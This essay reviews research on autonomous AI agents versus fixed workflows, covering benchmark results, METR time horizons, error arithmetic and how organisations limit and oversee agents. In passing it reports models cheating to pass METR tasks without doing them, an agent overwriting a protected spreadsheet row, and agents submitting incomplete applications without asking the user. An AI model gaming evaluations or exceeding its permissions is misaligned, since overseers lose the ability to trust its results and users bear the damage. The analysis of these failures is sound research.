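The single agent got 76.7% right. Five of the six multi-agent systems scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower. ChatEval scored lower despite using 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent. On the 371 school mathematics problems where Fu and colleagues could compare ChatEval's first and last answers, the discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only six wrong answers into right ones. Two other systems, CAMEL and Jarvis, used about a third of the single agent's tokens but scored seven or eight points lower.

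EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' instructions, was the exception. It gained three points while using 27% more tokens, and about two thirds of that gain came from one set of reasoning puzzles.

The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research and reading files. Jarvis, which plans a job and hands the parts to separate executors, answered 47% correctly against 38% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. This was a single run, so luck may account for some of the 15-question lead, but dividing the work more plausibly helps with research that has separable parts than with an arithmetic problem.

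There is little evidence from newer models. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports one pair of runs on Claude Opus 5 in which a single loop settled the same files as a multi-agent workflow at about 40% of the cost.

### Did the advantage in software repair last?

Fixed workflows had an early success in repairing software. The benchmark SWE-bench gives a system a real bug report and the code it concerns, then checks the repair with hidden tests. *Agentless* (2024) found the faulty code, wrote repairs and checked them in a fixed order, without letting the model plan or choose tools. On a smaller version of the benchmark, it had the best score of any open-source system, at low cost. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harnesses, reports scores of 38.8% for Agentless with GPT-4o and 23.2% for SWE-agent, a widely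 used agent loop.

Nobody has shown that this lead still holds with stronger models. The survey's scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73% to 78%, and all of them come from agent loops. One version of SWE-agent scored 49% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% with Opus 4. None of these results is for Agentless on Opus, so they don't prove that it would now lose.

A direct comparison favours agents. *OmniCode* (2026) tested SWE-agent, an agent, against Aider, which it classes as a pipeline, with both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. SWE-agent did better in most programming languages and types of task. A likely reason, according to *Kimi-Dev* (2025), is that a fixed pipeline struggles when a repair takes several rounds of small changes. Pipelines are still useful in training, as both *Kimi-Dev* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) report that practising the separate steps helps a model that later works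 as an agent.

A loop adds little when the job has only one step. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a model trained for SWE-agent's loop on writing a single method, a short named piece of a program. The model scored 66.6 without a loop, 39.6 in a loop limited to ten steps, and 63.5 in one limited to 75.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed workflow with agents. The workflow always follows the same order: propose a repair, run the tests, debug each failure, propose again. Within a stage, a small agent chooses which files to read, but its tools are limited. The agent that proposes repairs cannot edit files, and each debugging agent works on one failing test. Han and colleagues compared this design with other systems on 300 problems, using GPT-4.1 throughout. They gave every system the human-written tests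 that SWE-bench normally hides.

| System | Who orders the steps | Solved | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDFlow | People fix the stages; agents work within them | 88.8% | $1.51 | $1.70 |
| Agentless | People | 61.0% | $0.53 | $0.87 |
| SWE-agent | The model | 49.0% | $0.89 | $1.82 |
| OpenHands | The model | 47.8% | $1.32 | $2.76 |

These results can't isolate the effect of ordering, because the systems also had different tools. TDFlow's agents had a purpose-built debugger. Agentless could write up to 40 repairs for each problem and use the official tests to pick one, which Han and colleagues think explains why it performed well.

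TDFlow's results depended heavily on who wrote the tests. In a separate trial on 500 problems, mostly using GPT-5, it solved 94% with human-written tests but under 70% when a model had to write them. A good test states precisely what the repair must do, so success again depended in large part on a person's knowledge of the task.

### Stronger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 19-task comparison with a 2026 frontier model. The closest substitute is *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 650 company procedures. The procedures come from existing automations on Workato, which sells workflow software and employs several of the paper's authors. In one condition, the model reads a description of a procedure and writes a complete workflow, which then runs on about five cases with no further model calls. In the other, the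 same model works through each case in a loop.

The loop was more accurate with every model. It led by 41 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 with Claude Opus 5, on a score that combines whether it followed the procedure with whether it left the right records. It also made about 23 times as many model calls, averaged across three models.

This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, but in *AgentOrch*, unlike in their study, a model wrote the workflows. It wrote each one in a single attempt, without seeing it run. Many failures were simple mistakes, such as a step that referred incorrectly to an earlier result. When Liu and colleagues let eight models revise their workflows after trial runs, accuracy rose by six points on average. For the three models they examined in detail, 93% of the improvement came from workflows that were initially invalid.

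Each procedure also began as a working automation, and Liu and colleagues grade both conditions by how closely they match what that automation does. The original automation would therefore score close to 100%, while the loop on Claude Opus 5 scores about 68%. The comparison is partly circular, because a loop loses marks for reaching the right result in a different order. But order can matter, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a company may need an approval to come before a payment. A company that already has a working automation for such a procedure has little reason to replace it with a loop.

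*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that better models will never make it sensible to let an agent loop choose the order of steps that are known in advance. If the model makes each of $n$ ordering decisions correctly with probability $p$, it gets all of them right with probability $p^n$, while code follows the written order every time. Over 20 decisions, a model that is 99% reliable on each one gets them all right 82% of the time, and a model that is 99.9% reliable does so 98% of the time, so a better model removes most of the problem on short jobs. The calculation assumes that the loop never recovers from a wrong decision and that the programmer wrote the right order for every case.

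Other experiments suggest that letting a model change the steps helps more when the model is more capable. *OOPMAS* (2026) has a model write a new workflow for every question. With the small GPT-5-nano, these workflows got 51% of questions right, compared with 65% for a single workflow chosen beforehand by an automatic search. With GPT-5.2, the new workflows were ahead by about 27 points. In *ControlScope* (2026), a fixed program solved 13 of 20 tasks. When a reviewing model could rewrite the program during the run, it solved 10 to 13 tasks with a fast reviewer and 15 or 16 with one that reasoned at length.

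### How many cases repay the engineering?

The costs that Kumar and colleagues report include model fees but not the weeks people spent writing the workflows. On average, a workflow saved $0.0096 per case, so an extra engineering bill of $E$ dollars takes $E/0.0096$ cases to repay. If writing one workflow takes an engineer a week at $120 an hour, or $4,800, the workflow must handle 500,000 cases to break even. An online shop with 100 refund requests a day would take almost 14 years to handle that many, and a company with 10,000 a day would take 50 days.

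Few deployers would build a workflow for that saving alone, but wrong answers cost money too. Let $s$ be the saving in fees per case, $g$ the workflow's lead in accuracy and $w$ the cost of a wrong answer. The number of cases needed is

$$N = \frac{E}{s + g\,w}$$

With the average lead of 0.08 and a cost of $10 per wrong answer, $N$ falls to about 5,900, which the shop would reach in two months. In retail customer service, however, the workflow saved 2.3 cents per conversation but was right slightly less often. If that gap is real, then by the same formula the workflow loses money whenever a wrong answer costs more than 57 cents, even if the engineering is free.

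The assumed bill could be too high or too low. Higher model fees would make the saving per case larger. Revising the workflow whenever the shop changes its policy also adds to $E$. A loop is often easier to revise because its instructions are in plain language, and *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason to use a loop even for jobs that a fixed program could handle.

Building a fixed workflow takes much less effort if a model writes it. *Compiled AI* (2026) reports that this approach breaks even on tokens at about 17 cases, because generating the program takes 9,600 tokens once, while calling a model directly takes 552 tokens per case. That comparison leaves out the work a person does to specify the job and check the program.

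Kumar and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise workflows, using practice cases with known answers. Its best set of workflows averaged 0.76 across eight tasks, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built ones. The 0.76 is inflated because they chose the best round of revision by its score on the same cases they report. But Gemini had feedback on where each draft failed, which the models in *AgentOrch* lacked on their first attempt. Deployers who want to use this method need their own cases with known answers.

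A loop can supply records of how past cases went. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a production system that extracts fixed workflows from the logs of past agent runs. It estimates that an agent-directed run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a workflow that calls a model only at certain stages uses 1,000 to 5,000, and plain code uses none. The shop could run its refund loop on the first few hundred complaints, have a clerk check the outcomes, and turn the recurring sequences into code. The loop would still handle cases the code doesn't cover, such as the customer whose blender has sold out.

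## Do agents do better when a task takes hours or days?

The shop can turn past complaints into code because the same sequences of steps keep recurring. The steps in a job that would take a skilled person several hours seldom recur so consistently. Xu and colleagues describe this as a difference in openness, which is how much of a task the system has to discover as it works because nobody could specify it beforehand.

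A job that takes many hours in total isn't necessarily long in this sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page run by a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems. A thousand people could each solve one, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone who knows the earlier attempts can understand.

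Suppose each step of a long task has three possible outcomes, and each outcome requires a different next step. Ten steps then allow 59,049 sequences, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Many of these would merge in practice, but no programmer can write a branch for each. Long, open-ended tasks therefore rarely have a complete fixed workflow. The deployer has to choose between letting an agent loop run the whole job without limits and adding limits such as fixed stages, separate checks or approval prompts.

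### How errors build up

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, they all succeed with probability $p^n$. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step gets through 100 steps without error 37% of the time, and 500 steps under 1% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, those figures rise to about 90% and 61%.

That calculation treats every error as fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any damage. The chance of success becomes

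$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time ($p$) and repairs 90% of its errors ($r$), it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would do equally well. Repairing half of the errors raises the success rate to 61%, from 37% with no repairs. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

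An agent may not notice its own errors, so a deployer can add checks by a person or another program. Suppose each check takes as much work as ten steps and catches every error, and the agent redoes everything since the last check when an error is found. The expected work to finish a 100-step job, counted in steps, is as follows.

| When somebody checks | 99% reliable steps | 99.9% reliable steps |
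|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 301 | 122 |
| Every 25 steps | 180 | 144 |
| Every 10 steps | 221 | 202 |

Checking every 25 steps cuts the cost by 40% for the less reliable agent, but for the more reliable one it's cheaper to check only at the end. This supports giving better models more independence, but only on work that the agent can redo. The arithmetic also assumes that errors occur at random, so that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. METR's data suggest that this is often false.

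### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR starts with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then puts the model in a harness, often a ReAct loop or a commercial coding agent, and runs it six times on each task. Finally it fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

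$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from contractors who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour task" in much less time.

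METR's figures for four models, as first published, show a large difference between the two horizons. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Claude Mythos Preview date from May 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
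|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so these values are not strictly comparable.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

If an agent failed at a constant rate $\lambda$ for every hour of human work in a task, its chance of success would be $e^{-\lambda t}$. This is the continuous version of $p^n$. The two horizons would then be $\ln 2/\lambda$ and $\ln 1.25/\lambda$, and their ratio would be

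$$\frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32$$

for every model. All four ratios in the table are well below that.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for the model. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, it would have the same chance of success on every task of a given length.

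A small change to the model reproduces the gap. The change is to assume that the agent cannot do some fraction of tasks, whatever their length, and fails at a constant rate on the rest. If that fraction is 11%, the ratio falls from 0.32 to about 0.18, which is GPT-5's figure. At 16%, it falls to about 0.09, which is Opus 4.5's. The impossible tasks account for most of the failures that an 80% standard allows, so the agent's success rate is not far above 80% even on short tasks.

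Running an agent again helps when it fails at random, but not when it fails the same task every time. If deployers could tell beforehand which tasks an agent always solves, they could let it work alone on much longer tasks of that kind and leave the rest to people. METR's figures don't show whether anyone can tell this beforehand.

The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Three of the 80% horizons in the table are in that range, where a slight change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. Fithian also concludes that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

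### What the newest horizons leave out

Estimates of the longest horizons are also the least certain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the tasks gave little evidence of where its ability ends. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

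Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, so METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. METR got three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time doesn't measure reliable performance, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He is right that the chart doesn't show how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, which some deployers need. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that one faulty task could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

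Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks more broadly. As METR's own paper acknowledges, a program scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. Few would therefore test whether an agent avoids mistakes it can't undo, such as permanently deleting the wrong file. METR also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

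In November 2026, METR extended its tests to work relevant to AI research, evaluating public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Press coverage puts the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, because *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes them from The Information.

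The same update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mistakes on such tasks are hard to fix because no test fails when they happen.

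METR measures time horizons by running models in agent loops, so the results show how far an agent gets on its own, but not whether a bounded system with the same model would get further.

### Long work at a desktop computer

Results are much weaker outside software. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 jobs that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file a travel expense claim, which requires reading the policy, finding the receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges, and recovering an employee's details from an old report. A new email may change the task halfway through, and the agent should ask the user if the evidence is inconsistent. The agent can take up to 500 steps.

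| Model | Jobs fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

A person paid $50 an hour would do the median job for about $80. The figures in the last column also leave out the cost of checking which jobs the agent completed. Even with the best model, somebody would have to review five expense claims that all look finished to find the correct one.

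The agents completed a smaller share of longer jobs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of jobs that take a person 137 to 163 minutes, and the models in the comparison completed none of the jobs longer than that. Even among jobs that a person finishes within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents. One difficulty was an advert that drifts across the screen, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

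The agents could usually operate the software, but they mostly lost track of the job. In one purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is working, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval.

Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of any model's effort, so $r$ in the earlier formula was probably low. The agents could also ask a simulated user for help, but in a visa-related task the weaker ones submitted incomplete applications without asking for the missing financial evidence. A deployer who wants a person to decide such cases can't rely on the agent to stop and has to set the approval point in advance.

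Newer models would probably improve on these June 2026 scores, but a separate test from November suggests that long office work remains difficult. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave leading models realistic assignments in eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours each. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In the finance assignment, models had to find the relevant facts about a company purchase in about 2,000 files.

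### Adding structure around the agent

If agents lose track of long jobs and rarely check their work, a harness could do both for them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles, each of which a model fills:

- The manager keeps a written record of what the task requires and what is complete. It can't touch the computer. It picks the next subtask and states the conditions for accepting it.
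- The executor is an ordinary agent loop that carries out that one subtask within 30 minutes. It starts with an empty history, so it doesn't have to read through hours of earlier actions.
- The auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning, and the manager marks an item as complete only when the auditor's evidence supports it.

The cycle repeats up to 25 times. People set the roles, tools and time limits, and the manager model chooses each next step, so the system has bounded permissions and checks but an open plan.

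The fairest test used the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, and the same underlying coding agent with and without the added structure. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 jobs that mix graphical programs with typed commands, the structure raised completed jobs from 59 to 92. On one job, the agent working alone recognised that a dialog box had frozen but kept going back to it for more than 400 steps. With the added structure, the manager recorded which evidence was missing and sent later executors to collect it.

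The system used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench, so extra computing may explain part of the gain. It can't explain the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens. The effect on token use seems to depend on the model. On 17 game tasks, the structure tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repeats.

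With the structure, Qwen completed nine of 108 jobs on OSWorld 2.0, up from three without it. Opus 4.7 completed 12 of a subset of 34 jobs with the structure and seven without it. These comparisons are weaker because Ma and colleagues compared their own runs with the benchmark's published scores, and their system could use typed commands as well as the screen.

In the tests by Fu and colleagues, dividing mostly short problems among several agents usually lowered accuracy. Long tasks leave more room for structure to help, because agents can lose track of a long history and have more than one chance to catch an error. Li, Li and Huang (2026) found in *AutoSwarm* that the way agents divide the work still matters a great deal. Their system gives each agent a defined piece of work with conditions for accepting it, and a supervising agent must approve a result before another agent builds on it.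 On 20 long programming tasks, each run twice, the system raised the share of tasks solved by 10 to 15 percentage points with three different models, which is only four to six extra successes in 40 attempts for each model.

A larger experiment on 117 crafting puzzles from the game Minecraft shows which part of the design mattered. The puzzles require planning but don't take hours. All the systems used GPT-5.6 Luna.

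| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| AutoSwarm without stated acceptance conditions | 70.1% |
| Several agents that do not communicate | 70.1% |
| AutoSwarm without supervisory review | 61.5% |
| Single agent | 60.7% |
| One coordinator with three members | 48.7% |
| Group discussion and a vote | 39.3% |

Without the review, almost all of the advantage over a single agent disappeared. Discussion and central coordination made performance worse, and several agents working separately did nearly as well as the full system. The benefit seems to come from checking results before anyone relies on them, as expected from the error arithmetic. Each system had only one run, so differences of a few points could be luck.

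Few studies compare an autonomous agent with a bounded system on the same long task. The WeaveBench test comes closest, but its manager and auditor are both models, so it doesn't measure how much a person at the same checkpoints would help or how much time they would spend. A proper test would compare an agent alone, an agent with automatic checks, and an agent with a person who approves each stage, all using the same model and tools. It would count both the finished jobs and the hours people spent.

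### Long tasks at work

Data from AI companies suggest that agents work alone for much shorter stretches than the benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam examined what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use and estimated, in November 2026, that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous requests and broken tools.

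Naam calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference arises because a task's length is measured by how long a person takes to do it. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. Even a tenfold correction would leave the projections three or four times as long as the companies' figures. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the comparison is between a projection and a measurement, and employees choose which tasks to give to agents.

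OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Counting those tasks as autonomous work would overstate what the agents can do alone.

The same is true of the gains at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of models as assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Nobody ran the same research without people, so METR couldn't measure how much the people added.

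Agents working alone on open-ended research have handled the engineering better than the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

METR compared the cost-effectiveness of agents and people on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors spend about $2,500 of working time for each 1% gain in speed, a figure that METR calls very uncertain. Six models each worked alone with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Beyond about $3,300, a person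 was better value than the best agent. Agents were good value for small improvements, but additional spending on them produced smaller and smaller gains.

Agents do better on long software tasks when the result has to meet an exact standard. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and has described how agents ported it in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A port has to reproduce what an existing program does, so the agents could check their work against the original at any point, and the engineer did not have to judge every step.

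## How much independence do organisations grant, and what do they gain?

The engineer who supervised the Bun port could leave most of the work to agents because the original program provided a check on every result. Most organisations have no such check and give their agents much less independence.

### Inside the companies that build agents

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen had a system in full production, and six were running a pilot with real users. The researchers also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. The surveyed systems cover 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

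In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these systems helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but the model works out how to do each task. Only one team allowed open exploration. Its system maintains computer infrastructure. The system works in a sandbox, and its changes have to pass automated checks before they reach the live systems.

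The survey found the same caution. Of the systems it covered, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so sampling error alone could put the true value of the 68% figure between about 56% and 80%.

The main reason the teams gave was reliability. They found that errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, and that an agent might plan the same job differently each time. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers, so they relied on experts to judge the output. The insurance team may not learn of a mistake until it has cost money or delayed a patient's treatment. Older software was another obstacle because an agent had to fit its security and compliance rules.

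Many teams limited what their agents could access or who could use them, as well as how many steps the agents could take. One agent that investigates service failures can read the live systems but not change them, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Other teams gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, or released it only to their own staff, who could catch mistakes before customers saw them.

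These limits are less of a disadvantage than Gwern's argument about speed would suggest. About two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had work that could run in the background, sometimes overnight. Teams reported that agents taking minutes were still about ten times faster than people. When nobody is waiting for the answer, pausing for approval takes up the reviewer's time but has few other drawbacks.

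The sample is far from random, because Pan and colleagues started with teams they knew, expanded from there, and advertised the survey at agent conferences, in an online course and on social media. Companies that forbid their staff to discuss such systems are missing. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the industry. The models are also old by now, with Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 among the strongest that teams named. The reasons may still hold after the percentages change, because a better model doesn't give an insurance team faster feedback on its mistakes.

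### What users of one coding agent allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more activity, though from a single company. Part of it examines individual turns in Claude Code, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

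Experienced users give the agent more freedom than new users do, but interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure is over 40%. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every action and start watching for trouble.

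That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. The data on approvals come from people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. People also interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show whether approval prompts or interruptions catch dangerous actions.

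Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems made through its programming interface. It estimates that 80% came from systems with at least one safeguard, that 73% had a person involved in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The last figure is a share of calls, so jobs with many calls count for more. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. For example, if an agent makes 124 file edits and then sends one email to a customer in every job, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes one.

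Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer had someone review the work later. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

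### Could the models handle more?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily, when they should have jumped with each release if only better models mattered. This suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. But gradual improvements to the harness would also produce a steady rise, as would users switching to new models at different times.

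Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released two stronger models during those months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so employees may have intervened less because the models improved. In that case, the drop wouldn't show that the models could already handle more independence than they were given.

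Anthropic compares METR's 50% time horizon for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with its own 99.9th percentile running time of about 42 minutes. It acknowledges that a time horizon doesn't measure running time, so the two are not directly comparable. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. OpenAI later found that most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human help, which suggests that people have good reason to step in.

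Anthropic sells Claude Code and earns more when customers use more tokens, so it benefits when people let agents run longer. The same publication advises governments against requiring approval of every action. That doesn't make the claim false, and Anthropic did publish the January decline and the limits of its classifications. A better test would randomly assign some users fewer approval points for the same kind of work, then compare the results and the losses. Without such a test, the claim is believable for well-tested code, where a user who approves each edit may add very little. These data aren't enough to tell how large the overhang is, or whether it exists in other work.

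Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts in the subject, compared with about five for novices. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work they were doing. After accounting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom of the scale to the top.

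Expertise was also associated with success. Novice sessions ended in a success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. This suggests that independence is most useful when the person granting it can specify the job and recognise a bad result. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have looked more expert because their conversations went well.

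Both studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, though Anthropic acknowledges that other use is a substantial share of the total. That is a serious omission here, because the agent has the most independence when a program starts it with nobody at the keyboard.

### A company that doubled its output

Giving AI more independence is worthwhile only if the organisation gains something from it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main code. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January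 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. The finding that AI raised output is more convincing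 than the estimate of how much, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The April 2026 bill works out to about $19 per pull request, far less than the cost of an engineer's time.

Review was the bigger burden. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The study's rounded percentages, combined with the growth in volume, give a rough estimate of where the extra work went.

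| What people did with each pull request | Early 2025, per 100 | April 2026, from the same base |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. It gave AI more independence over what entered its product because people could no longer keep up, not because it had set out to do so. Gwern had predicted this pressure.

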